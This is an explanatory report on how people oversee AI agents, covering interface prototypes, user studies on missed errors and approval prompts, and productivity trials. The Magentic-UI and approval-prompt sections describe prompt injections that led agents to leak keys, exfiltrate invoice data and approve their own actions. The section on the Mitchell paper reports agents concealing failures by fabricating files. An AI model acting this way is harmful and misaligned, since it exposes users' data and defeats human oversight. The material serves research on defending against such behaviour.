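Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offers $100,000 grants for work on several open questions. One is how people can get live updates on a long agent task and steer it as it runs. Another is how to test real-time interaction, for which the company wants independent researchers to supply fair evaluations.

So far the design has done more to increase the model's input from the person than to help the person follow what the model is doing. The added input does help with direction, because the model wastes less work when it receives a correction immediately. But oversight depends mostly on how well the person can follow the model's work, and presenting 300 merges through speech is slow.

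OpenAI now uses a similar arrangement. *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (吕, 2026) reports the July launch of GPT-Live, a ChatGPT voice model that also listens while it speaks. It passes web searches and harder questions to a stronger model in the background, GPT-5.5 at launch. More than 150 million people already used ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. Atty Eleti, who leads the voice product, expects people to manage long-running agents by voice. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announces the model's release to other developers, who can also choose to have it delegate reasoning and actions. Real-time conversation evidently suits delegating work as well as steering it.

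Thinking Machines planned a wider release and larger interaction models before the end of 2026. Its main announcements since then concern a different family of models. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) mentioned the interaction system only as something the company had previewed. In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reported improvements "particularly in long-horizon autonomous work", although the company had complained in its essay that the field judges models by how long they can work alone. Later that month the company released a model small enough to run on a laptop, as Constantin reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026).

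### White-box agents

Unger and Narayanan want readable "white-box agents", which would address the problem that the background model raises. Developers judge today's black-box agents by their final output. Even when a black-box agent shows its steps, they may be baffling because they can be quite unlike those a person would take. A white-box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and drafts.

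Assumptions may be the most useful item on that list. Suppose the customer-records agent displayed the rule "same surname and same address means one customer". The manager could strike out the rule in seconds, whereas finding each family it had wrongly merged could take most of an hour.

White-box agents are a research proposal, and the main obstacle is the lack of records of how people work outside software. In Unger and Narayanan's example, a model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches behind them, might produce a new one in the same style but couldn't guide anyone through making it. The firm's customer table has the same gap, since it shows that a clerk kept the two Smiths separate but not why. Companies such as Mercor and Meta are collecting records of how people work, mostly to automate that work, but the records could also be used to train white-box agents.

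Even with good records, a model trained on them would learn to produce steps that look like a professional's, but its answer might not depend on those steps. One way to check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. That requires an interface that lets people edit a step and rerun the ones after it.

### Cocoa: a plan that both sides can edit

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) describe an interface of this kind for scientific researchers. They first interviewed nine doctoral students, who wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from tinkering with the material.

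Cocoa works inside a document. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes several plans. She picks one, which appears as a list she can edit like any other text. Each step has a switch that assigns it to her or to the agent. She might have the agent search for papers, then compare the papers herself. She can run one step at a time or run the whole plan, which pauses at each of her steps.

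When Cocoa's agent finishes a search, the papers appear in a side panel. The user can delete the irrelevant ones and add some that the agent missed, and the later steps use the corrected list. The user can also change an earlier step and run the plan again from there. If the change makes the rest of the plan incoherent, Cocoa replaces the later steps.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chatbot in 90-minute sessions. Both systems used GPT-4o and the same tools for searching the literature, and participants worked on tasks from their own projects. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Since the model and tools were the same, the interface probably explains the difference in steering, though the study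 can't show which of its features mattered.

Participants also spent less of the session reading output in Cocoa (34%) than with the chatbot (54%), and more of it correcting output or doing their own steps (15%, compared with 3% on the nearest equivalent in the chatbot). Feng and colleagues interpret this as a move from passive reading to active engagement. That may be right, but people who read less output may also check less of it. Participants deleted 16% of the papers and other items the agent produced, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent was reasonably precise. But the rate would be just as low if participants had overlooked bad items, and nobody compared their deletions with a correct list.

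Most participants in the laboratory gave the agent every step, including those Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. One said there wasn't time to do any. Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments, running experiments and reading papers closely. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea and, in the participant's words, "I don't trust the agent". People seem to direct more of the work once they know the system and care about the result, so a short experiment may underestimate how much they would use these controls. But the seven had volunteered for a second study of the same tool, and all sixteen worked in or near computer science.

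### Magentic-UI: handing control back and forth

Cocoa's agent mostly searches and summarises, so its mistakes stay in the document. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype that can do more damage because it browses the web, runs code and handles files.

Like Cocoa, it begins with a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before it runs. A coordinating program then assigns the steps to specialised agents and treats the user as another member of the team. The user watches the agent's browser in a window beside the chat. If the agent is about to book the wrong seat on a shuttle bus, she can click in that window to take control at once, choose another seat and hand the browser back. The agent can also hand control to her, for instance to enter payment details. Its instructions are to ask for help only after the other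 agents have failed.

Magentic-UI requests approval only for some actions, which its developers sorted by whether they are never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll without asking, since scrolling is never irreversible, but it needs the user's approval to upload a file, which always is. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model call checks each click and determines whether the user must approve it. The agent also needs permission to visit websites outside a list the user has set. This system implements the short list of risky actions in the 400-action example and has the same weakness, because the agent won't ask the user about a harmful click that the model classifies as harmless. The published tests don't measure how often that happens.

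The team tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, both alone and with a second language model playing the user. It completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, and 42.6% with a simulated user that had no such plan but ran on a stronger model. It asked the user with the plans for help in only 10% of tasks. People score about 92% on the benchmark.

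In 18% of tasks, the simulated user supplied the final answer, and the plan it had often contained the correct one. Those answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points in the first gain. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in whenever they like. But real people can also be distracted or wrong, so the true value could be lower.

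In an hour-long session, twelve people with some experience of agents used the system to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five participants wanted to use it frequently. Many liked editing the plan beforehand, but one said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the shopping basket, though participants did want to approve payments.

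Another participant felt confident leaving the tasks to run because the system seemed to have many safeguards. That confidence is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it means that approval controls can lead people to watch less.

The team also wrote 24 scenarios in which someone tries to misuse or trick the agent, for example with a fake browser update or a prompt injection (an instruction planted in a web page for a language model to read). None of these attacks succeeded against the default settings. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of possible attacks, which they weren't, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%.

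With Magentic-UI's protections switched off, prompt injections got the agent to leak private security keys and search email for login codes. One got it to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval step is therefore secure only to the extent that the agent can't reach the approve button. Magentic-UI keeps the agent away from the button by running it in a sandbox with its own browser. The sandbox also protects a user who approves something carelessly, because the agent still can't reach her files or accounts.

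### The four abilities compared

| | Interaction model | Cocoa | Magentic-UI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Speech and displays as they happen; background work only as the model reports it | The output of every step, but not all the material the agent drew on | Live browser, progress through the plan, list of actions |
| Understanding | She can ask questions at any time | Plain-language steps, each with its results | Plain-language plan, screenshots and follow-up questions |
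| Stopping | She can interrupt its speech; the announcement describes no control over background work | She can pause after a step or run one step at a time | She can pause at any time or take over the browser; risky actions wait for approval |
| Undoing | The announcement describes no undo | She can change an earlier step and rerun the plan, but replanning removes old steps | She can't rerun from an earlier step; the sandbox limits some damage |

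Magentic-UI gives users the most ways to stop an agent, but Cocoa has the best way to redo an agent's work. Four of Magentic-UI's twelve participants asked to be able to change a completed step and continue from there, which Cocoa allows. Part of Cocoa's advantage comes from its task, though, because a literature search can be rerun without harm, while rerunning a pizza order would place a duplicate order.

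Cocoa shows less of its work than it appears to. It used material from a participant's other plans without displaying this, and the participant, who was in the week-long study, wondered whether it was doing so. Magentic-UI had the opposite problem. Many of its participants found long histories overwhelming, and some had trouble working out what a task had done while they were looking elsewhere.

According to a primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, effective oversight also requires adequate knowledge of what a system can and can't do. None of the three interfaces can fully provide that knowledge. Magentic-UI's participants had never used it before, and several made requests just to find out whether it could handle them. One accepted plans leniently because they lacked a clear idea of how the system worked.

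The benchmarks published with these systems don't measure whether a person sees or understands what an agent is doing, or whether they can undo it. FD-bench v1.5 covers stopping only by measuring how a model handles interruptions in conversation. The user studies come closer to measuring oversight, but they rely on ratings, timings and interviews, and none counts the errors people missed. The Magentic-UI interviews include two errors that people noticed. One participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Another realised that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and chose to trust it anyway.

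## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

People supervised automatic machines long before language models existed, first in chemical plants and power stations and later in cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" explained why people do this job badly. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but still leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skill. They also struggle to pay attention, since even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A more reliable system makes both problems worse, because its operator gets less practice before an emergency.

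In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument, which she had based on industrial practice and other people's research. Their participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from specialists), and then the system failed. The automation had reduced participants' situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on), and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants with automated help perceived the information about as well as those working by hand, but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to participants passively receiving information instead of actively working on it. Participants who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

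In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments of this kind. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness and made people worse at handling automation failures. These harms were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information for the operator to choosing the action.

The machines in these experiments did narrow jobs, and an operator could learn what a normal reading looked like. An agent's work varies with every request, so its user often doesn't know what normal work looks like.

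### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the error counts missing from the earlier account of the Magentic-UI sessions. The twelve participants, working with the agent, got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the tuna recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

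The researchers then tried three shorter displays on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with clickable evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with its own questions, which may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it showed a sensible plan but not how badly the agent had carried out a particular step.

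For the final study, the team built the checklist into the full log and recruited twelve new people. Each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the standard log for four and the new display for the other four. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, a difference that could easily be chance. Counts calculated from the published averages show that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The whole gain came from participants wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers.

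When people did spot an error, they took about 40 seconds less with the new display, though this could be chance too. People who accepted a wrong answer felt more confident about it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This harmful effect was the only one whose 95% interval excluded zero, and it barely did. The green ticks may have contributed, since the display ticked every requirement listed as met in the agent's own record. The participants all worked for one large technology company, and the researchers prepared the highlights by hand. A real product would have to generate them automatically, presumably with more mistakes.

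*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people miss errors. (Co-author Pattie Maes argued for delegation against Shneiderman in 1997.) Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python asked a coding agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two had faults that made the supplied tests fail, and two had silent faults, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality.

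Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. In five of the 35, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant. Participants who missed the fault had usually failed to think of the right test, which is a harder problem than laziness.

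People's confidence gave little warning that they had failed to fix a silent fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where this happened, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

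Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The overall fix rate of 39% depends on which faults the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

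Interviews suggest that professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some assumed that the agent would follow its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on reading an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention.

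Shome and colleagues asked 31 people who were new to agents to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most managed these deliberately simple tasks, but the agents relied on users' trust before establishing any credibility, and they judged their own abilities poorly. A supervisor therefore can't rely on an agent to point out its weakest work. The study had no group working without an agent, so it can't show whether an ordinary interface would have served these people better.

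### Approving actions one at a time

Many agents ask permission before taking a consequential action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so she can't recognise the problem from the request alone.

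Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per prompt. Each person decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
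| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last prompt stated, in effect, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The log contained the same facts, but readers had to connect them themselves. After statistical adjustment, people approved harmful requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last prompt than with the log, with an interval from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The evidence that more information helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that arranging it this way helps. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people did equally badly with both prompts, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

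Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Half the requests in the test were harmful, and the volunteers had nothing else to do. I would expect a reviewer in an office to miss more, because harmful requests would be rare and she would have other work. Good prompts are also slow to read, and at 33 seconds each, the 400 approvals in the earlier calculation would take more than three and a half hours.

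Letting people set rules in advance can reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

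One group had to approve or block every action, and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, and participants blocked 54% of the seven. The third group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions.

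The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. The group that had to review every action approved only 40% of the same actions. People who had written "never" didn't receive these questions, so those who did were probably more lenient to begin with. But this can't explain the overall result, because the rules group blocked only 40% of overreaching actions even when those stopped by "never" rules are included, compared with 60% in the other group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, though Yan's experiment can't show that.

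Yan's figures should be treated with some caution. She counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, including some that many users might welcome. Even in the strictest group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan also added people to the rules group after the main recruitment, which weakened the random assignment.

In the second group, the model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 without hiding any overreach, but participants didn't become stricter. This doesn't show that a short list of risky actions would fail to help someone facing 400 prompts, because 18 are probably too few to tire anyone. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure approval fatigue. The evidence for it comes from older research into attention, from hospital staff who receive too many computer alerts, and from what users of agents report about themselves.

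### Doing a task or watching an agent do it

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing direct work with supervision. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the visitor's data. Each of the 22 participants used eight of the sites alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator and could let it continue or reject it.

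When supervising, people avoided the manipulation more often on ten sites, equally often on four and less often on two. On the site with the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. These results are weaker evidence for supervised agents than they seem, because Operator's own choices can explain much of the success on 11 of the sites. In a separate test without a supervisor, it had avoided those 11 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

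The other five sites are a better test of the supervisors. On average, people avoided the manipulation on these sites 54% of the time when supervising Operator and 33% when working alone. Supervision seems to have helped, partly because people often ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, which kept them safe but left the work unfinished.

People noticed less of the page when supervising Operator than when working alone, and reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59%. Several supervisors looked only at the item Operator had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made its choices. People could see the agent's actions without understanding them, which resembles what Endsley and Kiris found.

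Only about eleven people used each site in each condition, so the percentages are rough. Supervisors watched a recording, so they could not take over and correct a step. The people who worked alone had no AI help, so the study compared an agent with ordinary web browsing. A human-directed interface that flagged the ticked box might have done better than either.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

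These experiments find that people supervise agents imperfectly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that supervising agents gradually destroys the abilities it requires. Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents, which assumed that people could usefully keep some control. The new argument has five steps, and the evidence for them varies:

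1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can review them. User studies and interviews support this.
2. She falls back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever looks fluent or reasonable. Experiments support this, including those on web and coding agents.
3. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skill and critical judgement needed to check it. Observational studies and people's own accounts support this for other kinds of AI. For agents it is mostly inference.
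4. Her approvals become less informative, but developers still treat them as signs of success. This is an inference from how developers train and evaluate models.
5. Training then rewards whatever gets approved easily, which makes careful review even less likely. This is also an inference, based partly on research into sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

The claim that oversight weakens the overseer depends on the third step. One study cited for it observed doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, which is relevant to the loss of skill but doesn't involve an agent. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches.

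The experiments on agents show that people oversee them poorly from the start. None followed the same people for months, so they don't show that people get worse. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants improved within a session. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they learned how their first three solutions had done. This doesn't refute the third step, since a skill could improve within a session and still fade over a year.

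Mitchell and colleagues call the last two steps a "potential" feedback loop. Suppose the office manager is tired and approves an agent's report that it has checked all 300 merges. She would have spent longer on a report listing 12 doubtful families, and might have rejected some of the merges. If the developer trains on her responses, the model learns to write the first kind of report, even if nobody intends it. The manager then gets less information to review, and her next approvals are even weaker evidence that the work is correct.

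Mitchell and colleagues also describe a worse version, in which a model learns which kinds of failure supervisors rarely inspect and limits its failures to those kinds. They cite experiments in which agents hid failures, for example by fabricating files. Those experiments are good evidence that agents can conceal failures, but they don't show that agents learned to do so because their supervisors were tired.

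Developers can train models on automatic tests or feedback from other models instead of human approvals. Mitchell and colleagues fairly regard the move to AI feedback as a further loss of human correction. But it also weakens the loop they describe, because a tired person's approval no longer shapes the model.

Critics can say that the effects are modest and will shrink as people adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan that the user has to follow as it runs. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. In the coding experiment, frequent users of agents were no better at fixing silent faults, which suggests that experience alone doesn't teach people to check. But people improved after they saw their results, so they may adapt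 if someone shows them their mistakes.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are such tools. But they argue that an explanation can be wrong or lead readers to a conclusion before they have formed their own, and that no display can relieve a reviewer's exhaustion. Their argument is consistent with the finding that green ticks went with greater confidence in wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues' results are more encouraging for tool builders, because people with fuller prompts approved far fewer harmful requests.

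A third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated such alignment, and that laws and safety rules require human oversight now. They also argue that training on human preferences can't replace oversight, because it relies on the same human judgement, and people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful. This argument is strong against anyone who expects preference training to produce alignment, but weaker against methods that don't depend on users' ratings.

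### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list about twenty remedies. Some would change the agent's interface, while others would change the supervisor's job. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Remedy | What it would mean for the office manager | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | She judges whether two rows are one customer before seeing the agent's answer | An experiment on AI-assisted decisions found that making people think first reduced overreliance, but people may like such systems less |
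| Planting known errors | The firm slips in a false merge to see if she catches it | Airports measure baggage screeners this way; untested as a remedy for people who supervise agents |
| Reviewing work in batches | She sees all merges of one kind together, with every change marked | Proposed; Mitchell and colleagues cite no test showing that people catch more errors |
| Breaks and rotation | She reviews for a limited time, then does something else | Research on attention supports rest; untested with agents |
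| Regular work without AI | She cleans part of the table herself each month | Follows from Bainbridge's argument about practice; untested with agents |
| Tracking how she reviews | Software notices if she approves faster as the cases get harder | Proposed; Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use it for surveillance |

Planted errors are promising because real ones are rare. A reviewer who knows that a few false merges are coming has a reason to keep looking, and her employer can tell when she needs a break. In the coding experiment, the researchers similarly planted faults and then told people how well they had performed. People improved in the second round, even after the researchers accounted for which tasks they had done. But every participant received feedback, so practice could explain the improvement just as well. A firm would also have to keep planted errors out of its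 real records, because a planted false merge that reached the billing system would do the same harm as a real one.

Seeing 40 similar merges in a batch may help the manager spot a bad rule behind all of them, but it also makes an exception like the Smiths easier to miss, because she may check three and approve the rest.

Several remedies, such as breaks, audits and planted errors, work even when the supervisor has stopped paying attention, but they take time, which the firm bought the agent to save.

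### How well the experiments fit the dispute

Most of these studies compare ways of supervising an agent, as does *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). None of the experiments above compares an agent with a human-directed interface that runs the same model.

Some of the results apply to both designs, though. Automation bias can occur whenever a person is inclined to accept a suggestion, and the manager's table makes 300 of them. The coding experiment is a particular problem for advocates of human direction, because it shows that seeing the work in small pieces isn't enough for people who don't know what to look for. Its participants worked on one short function at a time, with the code in front of them, and could test it, edit it or question the agent whenever they liked. Their situation was much closer to that of the manager at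 her table than the manager at lunch, but they still failed to fix most of the silent faults.

The older research gives some support to human direction, because people who kept more control of the decisions stayed more aware of what was happening. But it supports giving people more control than many products do. Onnasch and colleagues found that problems tend to start when the machine chooses the action, which an interface does when it proposes a merge. An interface that only highlighted rows with the same address would leave that choice to the manager.

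An intermediate design would use the remedy with the most direct experimental support. The interface could show the manager both Smith rows, let her decide, and only then reveal whether the model's answer matches hers. It could reserve this for doubtful pairs, because doing it for all 300 would probably take longer than the original 50 minutes. An agent could ask her the same questions, but it would have to stop and wait for her answers, so for those pairs it would be working as a human-directed interface.

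## Performance with and without a person directing the work

How much a safer interface helps depends on how many people use it. Suppose users of one interface catch 90% of bad merges, but it is so slow that only a quarter of office managers use it. The rest hand the job to an agent and catch 30% of its bad merges. Across all the offices, people catch 45%. A faster interface that everyone used and that let them catch 60% would prevent more bad merges overall, although it would be less safe than the slow one in any single office.

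So how much speed and quality are lost when a person directs the work matters even to someone who cares only about oversight, particularly since competition already pushes companies from tools towards agents. The loss varies widely between tasks, and for some it has changed within a year.

### Where a person improved the work

*CowPilot* (2025) describes a browser extension with two modes. In autonomous mode, an agent carries out a web task from start to finish. In copilot mode, the agent proposes one step at a time, and the user can pause it, reject the step, or take a different step herself before handing control back. On tasks from five common websites, copilot mode had the highest success rate, 95%, and people performed 15.2% of the steps.

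That second figure understates how much the people did, because they also had to follow the agent's steps to know when to intervene. Someone who takes over for three steps in twenty still spends the whole task at the screen.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tested longer jobs by pairing an agent based on GPT-4o with people who needed a travel plan, an analysis of a table of data, or a survey of related research. Users preferred the joint work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research surveys. These rates exclude jobs that produced no finished result, and people may also favour work they helped to make.

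Both experiments used models that are now old and failed often, and almost any attentive person can improve on such an agent. With newer models, the percentages may change more than the ranking of the three tasks by how much the person helped. The person helped most with the travel plan, where a good result depends on what the traveller likes. This fits the argument that people have knowledge they haven't written down.

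### Where a person made it worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most thorough review of how well people and AI perform together, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

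The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who knew birds could probably tell when to ignore the AI, but people who couldn't spot a fake review had no good way to tell when the AI had missed one.

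The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations showed a loss on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and a gain on creative tasks, such as producing text or images. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the evidence for that gain is limited.

These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents existed, and in most of them people saw a suggestion and then made a decision. The average result also depends on how often the AI was better at the task than the person. It would be a mistake to quote that average as a fact about AI in late 2026, but the difference between the two cases probably still holds, because simple arithmetic predicts it.

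Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of its right ones. She raises the number of right answers when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is the same as *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a reviewer needs to be a little over twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to break even. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she needs to be 19 times as likely. If her skill stays the same, she will therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it as the AI improves.

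In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers using the best of the four approval prompts blocked about 76% of harmful requests and 14% of harmless ones, a ratio of just over five. If every mistake counts the same, reviewers this accurate improve results only when more than about 16% of requests are harmful. If letting a harmful action through is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, they improve results when more than about 2% are harmful. Requiring a person's approval can therefore lower the average quality of routine work but still be well worthwhile for payments and deletions.

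More recent evidence from medicine shows a way around the problem. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and machines made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out. But this method pools separate answers, and no one directs the AI's work. The study therefore gives more support to having the manager decide about the Smiths before she sees the model's answer than to having her watch the model work.

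### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial of AI-assisted programming. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

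The developers directed the AI themselves, mostly inside a code editor, so the trial tested fairly close human direction. Because it compared this with using no AI, it can't show whether an agent working alone would have been faster. It does show that people can be wrong even about whether a way of working speeds them up or slows them down. Users who abandon a human-directed interface because it feels slow may be making a similar mistake.

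METR started a second experiment later that year to see what had changed. For developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Either result could be due to chance, and METR doesn't trust them much because too many developers and tasks had dropped out. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that developers relied on AI so heavily that they would not work without it, even in a control group. METR thinks that AI probably sped up these developers by late 2025, and that the gain could be much higher among the missing developers and tasks.

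The refusals are evidence that people will bypass a slow design. These developers refused to work without AI before anyone had a reliable estimate of how much slower that was.

METR (2026) also ran a survey in May 2026, in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they remembered the first trial. An early look at respondents' published work suggested that the highest estimates were too high. The upward trend is believable because the experiments moved in the same direction, but the survey doesn't show how much of the gain came from directing AI and how much from letting it work on its own.

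### Work that agents finish alone

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid work agents can do from start to finish. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the index contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each agent's files with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

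| Model running the agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Summer 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summer 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

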